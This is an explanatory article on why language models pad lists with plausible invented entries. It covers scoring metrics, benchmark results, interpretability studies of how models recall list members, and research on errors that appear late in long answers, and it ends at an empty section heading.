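# Why language models pad lists with plausible invented members

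## What padding is and how it is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People ask such models for lists, such as a director's films, ten papers on a topic, or every request in an email. Padding consists of entries that a model adds to a list although they don't belong there, which make the list look complete or bring it to a requested length. It is a form of hallucination, the usual word for fluent false statements by a language model. Padding differs from other hallucinations in that the false entries appear among true ones, in the same format and the same confident tone.

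### One list and its scores

Suppose a user asks for ten feature films by the French comedian Jacques Tati. Tati directed only six: *Jour de fête*, *Les Vacances de Monsieur Hulot*, *Mon Oncle*, *Playtime*, *Trafic* and *Parade*. The imaginary answer below contains every common fault.

| | Entry | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Mon Oncle* (1958) | true member |
| 2 | *Playtime* (1967) | true member |
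| 3 | *Les Vacances de Monsieur Hulot* (1953) | true member |
| 4 | *Jour de fête* (1949) | true member |
| 5 | *Trafic* (1971) | true member |
| 6 | *Soigne ton gauche* (1936) | real short film with Tati as its star; René Clément directed it |
| 7 | *Monsieur Hulot à la gare* (1962) | no such film |
| 8 | *Monsieur Hulot prend l'autobus* (1964) | no such film |
| 9 | *Monsieur Hulot au grand hôtel* (1975) | no such film |
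| 10 | *Monsieur Hulot's Holiday* (1953) | entry 3 again, under its English title |

Precision is the share of listed entries that are true members. Five of the ten qualify (the repeat earns nothing), so precision is 5/10, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the true members that the list contains: five of six, or 0.83, because *Parade* is missing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number:

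F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.833 / 1.333 = 0.625

Doubling the number of true members found and dividing by the length of the list plus the size of the true set gives the same figure, 10/(10 + 6). This form makes it easy to see how the figure changes as entries are removed.

| The list after each cut | Entries | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.625 |
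| Without the repeat | 9 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.667 |
| Also without the three titles that do not exist | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.833 |
| Also without *Soigne ton gauche* | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.909 |
| Also without *Trafic* | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.800 |
| *Mon Oncle* alone | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.286 |

Removing a false entry from a list raises precision and F1 without changing recall, while removing a true one lowers recall and F1. A model that names only the film it is most confident about gets perfect precision but is of little use, so a low rate of false entries means little without a count of the true entries that remain.

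Recall alone misleads in the opposite direction, because extra entries can't lower it. *QO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for retrieving records of events, reports recall, so it also checks for overlong lists by dividing the size of each list by the size of the true set. (For the Tati list the ratio is 10/6, about 1.7.) Nearly all the retrieval systems it tested tended to return too few entries, or none.

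Benchmarks also score repeats differently. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark for research agents, counts only distinct answers, which removes the tenth entry and raises precision to 5/9. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) matches each entry to at most one true member, so the repeat counts as an error and precision stays at 5/10.

A cruder measure counts entries without judging each one. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) says that a list over-counts when it has more entries than there are true members, excluding repeats and placeholders such as "N/A". The Tati list has nine distinct entries, but there are only six films, so it over-counts by three. The measure is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it can miss padding in a list that also omits true members. The six-entry version in the table above does not over-count, because it wrongly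 includes *Soigne ton gauche* but leaves out *Parade*.

### Bad entries and missing ones

An invented member is a padded entry that does not exist, such as *Monsieur Hulot à la gare*. A wrong-kind item is real but does not belong in the list, such as *Soigne ton gauche*, or Pluto in a list of the planets, an example that Gupta and colleagues use. Someone checking the list can catch the invented title by searching a film database, but *Soigne ton gauche* has an entry there, so they also have to check who directed it.

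Published figures often count the two together. For example, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe the film *Wonderlus* as hallucinated because a model listed it among the winners of the Silwerskerm Award. The film exists and was nominated but did not win. Other entries fall between the two because they match something real only in part. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of the references in computing-education research, classifies a reference with a real title and venue but no correct authors as hallucinated.

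Under-listing, the opposite fault, means leaving out true members, including those the model could have recalled. It is at least as common in some settings. On the 900 questions of Gupta and colleagues, the two best agents of late 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, gave every right answer plus at least one wrong one 10% and 8% of the time. Subtracting the other categories shows that about 14% and 13% of their answers included only some of the true members, with or without wrong entries. These agents search the web, and they can stop searching too early as easily as too late.

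### Why a padded list is hard to catch

A reader may check several entries in a padded list without finding a false one, whereas the first look-up exposes a wholly false answer. If two of the 40 references in a bibliography are invented, a reader who looks up five at random will miss both with probability (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%. In the Tati list, seven of the ten entries name films that exist, so a reader who checks only whether each film exists will accept all seven.

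Correct entries can also lead readers to trust invented ones. Someone who recognises *Playtime* and *Mon Oncle* in a list of Jacques Tati's films has some reason to think the source knows his work, and so trusts the titles further down. The nearest thing to direct evidence for this comes from language models acting as judges. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that such a judge, when it sees a whole list at once, tends to accept it if most entries look plausible. Its verdicts agreed poorly with those of human graders, so the researchers had it grade entries one at a time instead.

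The evidence about human readers is more circumstantial. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations that the detection firm GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Of the 53 papers, 49 contained only one or two invented citations, which is consistent with the idea that a few inventions pass unnoticed among genuine references. But two of the citations showed signs of an unfinished template, one of them with "Firstname Lastname" in place of an author. Anyone who read those reference lists would have noticed this, so part of the explanation must be that reviewers do not check references, regardless of what surrounds them.

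In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list of 15 books, of which only five were real, according to KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The writer admitted to using AI and not checking the result. The real books came last, starting at the eleventh entry, as Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) pointed out, though it is unclear whether the model or the writer chose that order. Futurism found that some of the first ten titles did exist, but that other people had written them. With no real entries before them, those ten were credible because they named well-known authors such as Isabel Allende, which shows that an invented member can seem credible because of a true detail it contains as well as because of the real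 members around it.

### How a model writes a list and ends it

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around it picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they produce it the same way.

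The model's vocabulary includes an end token, which marks the end of an answer. Writing stops when the software picks it. In the ordinary process, the only other thing that ends a list is a cap on length. After the fifth Tati film, the model assigns some probability to the end token and some to a line break, which leads to a sixth entry. The list is as long as it is because the software picked the line break nine times.

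Developers build these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and picks up facts about the world along the way. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and on preferences between pairs of answers. Most of what the model knows about Tati comes from pretraining, while the later tuning does more to shape what an answer to a request for ten films looks like.

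A model can list the members of a set using only its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, or it can take them from a text supplied by the user or a search tool. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that adding the right Wikipedia page to the prompt raised the score of every model they tried this with.

### Three kinds of list

What counts as padding depends on what the true members are, and lists differ in this.

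A closed list has a known full set, such as Tati's features, the planets or the winners of a prize, so precision and recall both apply. If a user asks for ten items and six exist, a correct answer gives the six and stops, preferably with a remark that there are no more. But in *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for more items than exist and counted only a refusal as correct. GPT-4, by now an old model, answered 39% of these prompts, and on average 65% of the items it listed were wrong. Refusing is clearly right for one of their examples, a request for two continents with the letter "v" in their names, since there are none. But a model that refused the Tati question would withhold six films that the user wanted. The scoring also gives no credit for answering in part and saying that the list is short, which is a more useful way to abstain.

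An open list has no fixed full set. The request "Suggest ten papers on coral bleaching" has a great many good answers, so recall has no clear denominator, and evaluation has to rely mainly on precision, together with a count of the usable entries. On a popular topic, ten papers surely exist, but the model may not be able to name ten reliably. On a narrow topic, there may not be ten papers to name. In both cases, the model should list the entries it can name reliably and note that there are fewer than ten. The summer reading list was also an open list, and ten of its 15 entries were false even though thousands of real novels would have been suitable.

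When a model extracts a list from a document, the document determines which items belong on it. Barali and Paudel report a case in which Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was asked for at least three requests from an email that made only one. It returned the request, a sentence that asked for nothing and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". This output has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, although every word of it was in the email. They consider an output correct if it lists the true items and then either stops or uses a placeholder or note to show that the list is short.

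The researchers grant that a model that pads is partly doing as it was told. In their set-up, a schema (a template for the output format) set a minimum number of entries, while the instruction asked for all the requests in the email. When an email contains only one request, the model cannot truthfully satisfy both. They give priority to the instruction because it concerns the document in hand, whereas people write a schema once for many documents they have not yet seen. Their other argument seems stronger. If the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries. Some padding also occurs without a minimum. The eight recent models in their main test over-counted on 34.5% of the same documents when the prompt stated no number.

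### Four candidate causes

Several things could produce the Tati list, and more than one may be at work in the same answer.

The simplest explanation is a gap in recall. The model fails to retrieve *Parade*, or knows five films well and the rest of the career only vaguely, and it fills the gap with something similar. If this were the only cause, padding would almost disappear whenever the model had a text containing the full set, and the email shows that it does not.

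Padding may also come from a learned list length. Tuning may have trained the model to produce about ten entries in lists like this, which would keep the end token improbable after the fifth or sixth entry, regardless of what the model has learned about Tati. This would cause padding even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular number of entries.

The effect of the requested count, the "ten" in the user's question, is the easiest to isolate because an experimenter can change or remove the number while holding everything else fixed.

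The last candidate is poor calibration. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or internal, matches how often it is right. Each possible entry has an item probability, the chance that it is a true member given what the model knows, and a well-calibrated model would give *Monsieur Hulot à la gare* a much lower probability than *Playtime*. If a model's internal confidence separates the two and it lists both anyway, the fault lies in how it uses that information. If its confidence in the two is equal, instructing it to leave out doubtful entries can't help much, because it can't tell which entries are doubtful.

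## How a model recalls the members of a list

Knowing how a model recalls a list successfully helps in judging whether padding starts with a gap in recall. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) traces recall inside two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, as they answer requests such as "List three cities from China". Before each entry, both models raise the scores of all three answers and then lower the scores of any already listed.

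### Raising every answer, then lowering some

Both models have 32 layers. For every token in the text so far, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector twice. First, attention copies in a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes the vector without using any other token. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

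Suppose the model has listed Beijing and Shanghai and is about to write Guangzhou.

1. In the middle layers, attention carries the subject, China, to the final token.
2. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs use the subject to raise the logits of all three cities, although two are already on the list.
3. From about layer 28, attention to "Beijing" and "Shanghai" lowers the logits of those two, and the MLPs strengthen the effect.
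4. In the last few layers, attention and the MLPs raise the answers again, especially the unused one, and Guangzhou comes out on top.

A model could also avoid repeats by directing its attention differently at each step, so that it never raised an answer it had already given. Yan and Jia considered this design too. The evidence against it is the second step, which they observed through early decoding. This technique takes the output of a single attention or MLP layer and passes it straight through the model's final normalisation and scoring matrix, as if no other layer existed:

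logits = U · LayerNorm(z)

Here z is the layer's output at the final token and U is the matrix. The layer raises a token's score when the logit is positive and lowers it when the logit is negative.

Causal tracing tests whether the model's answer depends on what a layer contributes, which early decoding does not show. The researchers added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less probable. They then restored the original activity of selected components and measured how much of the probability came back. The largest increases were about 0.55 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention mattered most in the middle layers at the final token. The MLPs mattered in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the final token. Adding noise to the earlier answers had effects of similar size, so the model relies on both the subject and the earlier answers.

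An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) outputs a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so the share that comes from chosen tokens can be isolated. Token Lens, a method that Yan and Jia introduced, keeps only the terms p × v for those tokens, where p is the attention weight and v is the vector that the head reads. It adds up these terms, combines the heads and decodes the result early into logits. In the last layers, attention to an earlier answer gives that same answer a negative logit.

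MLPs can't attend to earlier tokens, so the researchers studied them with a knockout. They set all attention from the final token to the chosen tokens to zero and compared the MLPs' output with and without that attention. The comparison showed that the MLPs use earlier answers to lower the scores of those answers and raise the scores of the ones still to come.

The data came from 168 countries and their cities, 2,077 artists and their songs, and 8,790 actors and their films. Yan and Jia kept only lists in which all three answers were right. For Llama, that was 73% of the countries but only 13% of the artists and 15% of the actors. Some lists were lost to strict matching, which counted "Mission: Impossible" as wrong if the data had "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Their account therefore describes successful recall in lists of only three answers, with one prompt wording for each model and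 dataset. They also say it is hard to distinguish where a model looks up a fact from where it amplifies one it has already found.

### What is left when the known members run out

Yan and Jia left hallucinated lists to future work, so what happens when a model has stored too few answers is an inference from their mechanism. As a simplification, treat the logit of a candidate entry x as a sum:

logit(x) = type(x) + link(x) − given(x)

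The first term is how well x fits the kind of thing requested, and the second is how strongly the model associates x with the subject. The third is large if x is already on the list and zero otherwise. Suppose a model recalls five of Jacques Tati's films, each with a logit of 9, and listing a film lowers its logit by 8. Three near neighbours, perhaps the short *Soigne ton gauche*, an invented Hulot title and a comedy by another director, have logits of 6, 5 and 4. These numbers are made up, but they convert to probabilities in the standard way, with each candidate's probability proportional to e raised to its logit.

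| Tati films already listed | Combined probability of the three neighbours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 97.8% |

Once the known films are no longer candidates, their neighbours become the most likely entries. The neighbours' logits stay the same, but their probabilities rise because all the probabilities must add up to one. The calculation includes no check on whether the best remaining candidate is good enough. It applies once the model has written "6." and some entry has to follow. Whether the model writes "6." depends on the end token.

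Some direct evidence supports the idea that a whole category gets a boost. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small research model, completes single facts such as the country where the Colosseum stands. Some of its attention heads raised the scores of many countries, whatever the landmark. The MLPs did too, and they gave the correct country no advantage over the others. Other heads raised the scores of facts about the subject, whatever the question, so a prompt about Michael Jordan's country still raised the score of "basketball". The correct answer gets the highest score because it receives both boosts.

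If the right answer is missing, the remaining candidates have only one strong boost. For Tati, these would be films by other people, or things connected with Tati that don't answer the question. The second group could be one source of items of the wrong kind. This account may fit current models less well, since Chughtai and colleagues found early signs that the boost to a category depends more on the subject in larger models.

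The knockout result suggests a further pull. If each listed entry raises its relatives, then one invented Hulot title should make another more likely.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran print two answers that fit the inference but don't test it. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, for the all-tournament team of a 2018 college basketball regional. It named four of the six players and wrongly added Grayson Allen, who played for Duke, like three of the true members. They also asked Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba, for the Academy Awards won by *All Quiet on the Western Front*. It listed all four but wrongly added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound. Best Picture and Best Director came first, though, so a model can list false entries before it has listed all the true ones. In terms of the sum above, a famous category can score higher than a true member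 from the start.

### Where suppression fails

Models can fail to suppress items already listed, as well as fail to recall new ones. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2025) gave six models a shuffled list, such as a range of numbers, with one member removed and asked for the missing one. The models were leading ones from mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some smaller relatives. They began to answer with items already on the list when it reached around 100 items, and the repetition rate rose steeply in all six beyond 256 numbers. Repeats also became more common as lists of films that a person had watched grew longer. In these tests the repeated items came from the prompt, but Sileo also noticed many repeats within a list that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated when asked to name 200 films released in 2022.

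Sileo's explanation is that a model has to compare each candidate with every listed item at once, and that this comparison overloads as the list grows. Checking one named item is easier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could say whether a given number was on the list with at least 75% accuracy on lists below 1,024 items, where guessing would give about 50%. In Qwen 3 4B, a newer small model, attention concentrated on the number if it was there and spread across the list if it was not. The first version of the paper, Sileo (2024), instead proposed that each layer can move the candidate away from some listed items, but that the model has too few layers to do so for many. This fits Yan and Jia's finding that suppression happens only in the last few layers, though neither set of experiments establishes which explanation is right. Training Llama on 500 lists of numbers reduced the errors on similar lists,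 but not on longer lists or lists of films.

A list of ten entries is far below this limit, so a repeat in it probably has another cause. Suppression acts on the tokens of the earlier answer, so it may not stop the model from repeating a film under another title. *Monsieur Hulot's Holiday*, for example, begins with different tokens from *Les Vacances de Monsieur Hulot*.

Models also have difficulty noticing that a member is missing, because a missing member has no token to attend to. In *Absence Bench*, Fu et al. (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, reached an F1 of only 69.6% on material averaging about 5,000 tokens. A model that overlooks gaps even when given the original is unlikely to notice them reliably in a list written from memory.

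### How much models fail to recall

*ListQA*, the benchmark by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, shows how large the gap in recall is. It has 9,045 questions based on 3,765 Wikipedia tables. Answers have three to ten members, 4.7 on average. Some questions ask only for names, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a certain award. Others also ask for details, such as the year a stadium opened and its capacity, and an entry then counts only if the details are right.

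To score an answer, the researchers first measure the word overlap between each entry and each true member. They then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap (the linear assignment problem). A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades each pair, and any unpaired entry counts as wrong. In a check of 3,313 entries, 99.7% of the pairings were correct, and the model's grades matched human grades 92.8% of the time.

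Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 36.5%. It scored 44.5% on questions that asked only for names and 24.9% on the other questions. Claude Opus 4.7 followed at 35.0%, and most models scored below 20%. With reasoning, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% in April 2026. That model can't run without reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of its lead comes from reasoning and how much from better knowledge.

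The length of the true list made little difference, with scores typically only one to three points higher on questions with exactly three members than on those with more. Every model did better on questions about timeless facts than on questions limited to certain years. The researchers attribute this difference to how often training texts repeat a fact. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39% of the questions. Some of those zeros must reflect a wrong detail or format, but they suggest that a model often recalls no correct members to begin with.

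The researchers then gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page behind each question and told them to answer only from that page. This would help a great deal if a model had failed because it lacked the facts, but little if it could not assemble a list. The gains ranged from 34 to 65 points.

| Model | F1 from memory | F1 from memory, with reasoning | F1 with the page, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
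| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 37.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 36.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 18.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | not tested | 37.6% |

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored well below GPT-5.4 mini from memory but above it when both were given the page. Its low score therefore came mainly from poor recall. Ministral 3 3B, the smallest model in the test, still made many errors when given the facts.

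In Barali and Paudel's email task, by contrast, the models padded their lists even though they had the full text. The requested count probably explains part of the difference. The *ListQA* prompt says that every answer has three to ten entries. This is always true, unlike the minimum in the email task, so a model with the page can satisfy the prompt without inventing anything.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

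The page test can't distinguish a fact missing from a model's parameters from one that is stored but not recalled. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws this distinction and identifies recall as the bottleneck, which would mean that many errors involve facts the model has stored.

Researchers can look for facts stored in a model by letting it reason before it answers, since this adds no new information. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) does this with models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, and treats reasoning as a way to access knowledge already in the parameters. Each of its questions has a single answer, so it doesn't show how reasoning affects recall of a list.

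*ListQA* allows a rough comparison, for lists, between the gain from reasoning and the gain from the page. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 9.2 points, about a fifth of what the page added. The share was about 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 4% for Gemma 4 31B. These shares are a lower limit on how much the models had stored, because a model can fail to recall a stored fact even with reasoning, and Opus had only 2,048 tokens to reason with.

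Reasoning also made the lists more accurate, not just longer. On questions that asked only for names, scored by plain text match, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 36.7% without reasoning to 42.2% with it, and its precision rose from 40.1% to 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. Precision would have stayed flat if the models had only added more entries of the same quality.

### Too many entries or too few

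A low F1 can come from lists that are too long, too short or filled with wrong entries. Human graders measured precision and recall for three models that answered about 200 questions without reasoning. The average list length is the number of graded entries divided by the number of answers.

| Model | Entries per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
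| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 7.0 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The lists in the benchmark have an average of 4.7 true members, and Qwen clearly wrote too many entries. GPT-5.4 and Opus came close to the right length, but more than 60% of their entries were wrong and they missed more than 60% of the true members. Their main fault was writing false entries in place of true ones. Some entries counted as false may be true, since the researchers checked each reference list against a single Wikipedia table, but that can hardly explain an error rate this high.

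Models also list too few members, sometimes fewer than the prompt requires. When the prompt set a minimum of three entries, Claude Opus 4.6 gave only one or two on 12% of the questions, GPT-5.4 mini on 14% and Gemma 4 31B on 29%. Reasoning reduced the rate of short lists from 20% to under 1% for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B but raised it to 22% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini's F1 and precision also improved, which would make sense if it had used the reasoning to drop uncertain entries.

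Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared three instruction-tuned open models with their base versions, which had only been through pretraining. The tuned versions all had a higher F1, but they also wrote lists of one or two entries more often. The rate rose from 4% to 29% for Gemma 4 31B, from 6% to 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B and from 10% to 20% for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. The researchers suggest that tuning may make models more conservative. The comparison is uneven, though, because the base models saw five example answers in the prompt and the tuned models saw none. Every example had at least three entries, so the base models may have copied the length of the examples.

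## What models write when the known members run out

The calculation with Jacques Tati's films suggests that once a model has listed the members it knows, their near neighbours become the most likely next entries. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) put real models in that position by asking for 25 members of sets that have far fewer. The models usually wrote true entries first, then false ones, and finally repeats.

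### Twenty-five planets

The researchers collected nearly 300 candidate questions, some with ChatGPT's help, and kept 95 that had a complete set of short, widely known answers. No set had more than 15 members. Each prompt was the start of a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", with "1." on the next line. The models, now dated, were Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo. Most tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so chance played no part.

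One answer about the solar system listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, all of which astronomers once counted as planets. The other 12 items were repeats. Pythia-1B listed the four points of the compass, then added up, down, left and right.

| List requested | True entries | New false entries | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 planets in the solar system | 8 | 5 | 12 |
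| 25 cardinal directions (Pythia-1B) | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 25 halogens (OLMo-1B) | 4 | 15 | 6 |

The halogen list is less orderly. It starts with caesium and neon, and chlorine comes only after sulphur and phosphorus. All the false entries in the table are wrong-kind items. Ivgi and colleagues also call these hallucinations, so their figures combine them with invented members.

To test whether the order could be chance, they gave each true entry a 3, each new false entry a 2 and each repeat a 1. Their ShiftScore is the share of neighbouring pairs in which this label stays the same or falls:

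ShiftScore = (number of pairs with fᵢ₊₁ ≤ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of entries and fᵢ is the label of entry i. The planets list scores 24/24, or 1, whereas shuffling its labels would give about 0.67 on average. The halogen list has three rises, so it scores 21/24, or 0.88, against about 0.71 for shuffled labels. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which is probably a misprint. If the researchers computed it that way, the test shows only that labels come in runs, and the evidence that true entries come before false ones is in their charts of individual lists, where this order nearly always holds.

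For 14 models, they compared the scores with the average for 1,000 random orders of the same answers, using their own questions and 100 others from an existing dataset. In every case, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 million times. Part of the order is built in, since an entry can count as a repeat only after it has appeared once. The informative part is that true entries come before false ones.

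The repeats fit the Tati calculation less well. In that simplified sum, every listed entry's score drops by the same amount, so the planets, which presumably had the highest scores to begin with, should be repeated first. Instead, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas and Juno filled all 12 remaining places, and Pythia-1B repeated only up, down, left and right. A model that runs short of candidates seems to copy the most recent part of its own list, and the sum doesn't account for this copying.

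### Larger models invent where smaller ones repeat

Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and its developers trained them all on the same data in the same way. The larger models listed more true entries and more false ones, and repeated themselves less. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same pattern, as did individual models over the course of training. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself, but it later listed more true and false entries. One reason may be that a model needs some knowledge of a category before it can produce a plausible false member.

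Instruction tuning had a similar effect. The tuned models repeated themselves less and wrote more false entries than their base versions. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version wrote fewer entries of every kind because it often stopped early or changed the subject. The share of false entries among those it wrote was about the same as in the base version.

Ivgi and colleagues also tested lists with no true members by asking about people who do not exist, for example with "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura". False answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repeats became less common. None of the models declined to answer. But these were base models, which only continue a text, and a document that opens with this line would normally go on to name 25 manga. Their answers are therefore weak evidence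 that they had no sign the artist was fictitious.

The same applies, more weakly, to the test without a number. When the prompt said only "The following colors are in the Olympic rings", the average number of repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as model size increased, and the number of false entries rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The number 25 therefore can't be the only reason for the false entries. But base models rarely end a text early, whatever they know about its subject.

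When told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, nearly all the tuned models wrote more false entries than before. For base models, the researchers instead began the prompt with three short, complete lists, such as the two moons of Mars, each followed by a new list. Pythia and OLMo still wrote more than seven false entries on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often moved on to another subject, in some cases leaving as many as 20 of the 25 places empty on average. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that such behaviour is unavoidable under uncertainty, because at least some of the models could stop early when the prompt included examples of short, complete lists.

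When the researchers sampled randomly from Pythia-12B and raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens are picked, the model repeated itself less but produced more false entries and fewer true ones. They found the same pattern with other models and with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. If the first token of a true entry has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling from the unmodified probabilities misses it almost half the time.

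It isn't clear how far the order of true, false and repeated entries holds in current models. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had much newer models write lists from memory, but did not measure how accuracy changes from the first entry to the last. Most evidence since 2024 on errors late in a response comes from continuous text.

### Three explanations for late errors

Biographies can drift similarly to lists. In one example from Ivgi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B began with the actress Elsa Pataky's films, then made claims about her parents and brothers that her Wikipedia page did not support, and finally restated earlier sentences.

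There are at least three possible reasons why errors come late. The first is error propagation, where one error makes the next more likely, as when one invented Hulot film leads to another. The second is that the model handles text less well as it gets longer, so the tenth entry would be less reliable even if the model knew 20 members. The third is that the model writes what it knows best first and has only doubtful material left for later.

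Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested all three with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and varied only the length they requested. Software split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support them. On a sample of 786 facts, the software agreed with human judges 89% of the time.

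The sources supported 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies, 92.2% in 200-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word biographies. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, the supported share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages hide how much worse the added material is. Suppose that a longer biography keeps the facts of a shorter one and has as many facts per word. The precision of the added facts then follows from the averages:

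- words 101 to 200: (200 × 92.2 − 100 × 94.5) / 100 = 89.9%
- words 201 to 500: (500 × 90.5 − 200 × 92.2) / 300 = 89.4%

On this estimate, precision drops by about five points after the first 100 words and then hardly changes. That looks more like a small core of well-known facts followed by a larger set of less reliable ones than like a steady decline.

**Error propagation.** The researchers marked each fact as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then measured how strongly each mark correlated with the ones after it. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next fact and close to zero beyond that. They call this effect weak and short-lived, but if one fact in ten is wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means the next fact is about twice as likely to be wrong after an error (19%) as after a correct fact (9%).

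They also planted an error in the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let GPT-4o continue from there.

| Part of the biography | Precision with the original opening | Precision with the altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

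The planted error did not spread, but a birth date that is off by a year has little effect on the rest of a biography. An invented film might lead to more errors in a list, because it sets a pattern for the next title.

**Long context.** GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, which varied in length, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section's precision was 92.5% after about 100 words of early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the opening section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section got longer. This is good evidence that a few hundred words of earlier text don't lower precision, and most lists of ten are shorter than that.

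To test for exhaustion, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two, pooling the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same length. Splitting the answer raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. The total length was the same, so long context can't explain the gain. Exhaustion would produce it, because 200 words on a topic use up less of what the model knows about it than 400 do. However, changing the topic might also interrupt a run of related errors, so the comparison doesn't fully separate exhaustion from short-range propagation.

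One of their examples also shows that late errors don't always come from missing knowledge. In a 200-word text on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word version dated the appointment to February 2010. The model could produce another date for the same event, so it had not simply run out of facts about it.

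### From biographies to lists

The biographies suggest that a model tends to put its most reliable facts first, which would explain why true entries come first in Ivgi and colleagues' lists. They can't show what happens when nothing true is left, because there is always something more to say about a person. A model short of facts can also fill a biography with statements that are hard to fault, such as praise for a judge's commitment to justice, but in a list each new entry has to be another name.

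The decline in a closed list can therefore be much steeper. GPT-4o's precision fell by four points over 500 words, whereas the entries in the planets list were all true through the eighth and all false from the ninth on. Exhaustion is certain in that case, because there is no ninth planet to name. It is still unclear how much the other two causes add, and how they affect lists in which the model stops recalling members before the true ones run out.

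### Errors that breed errors

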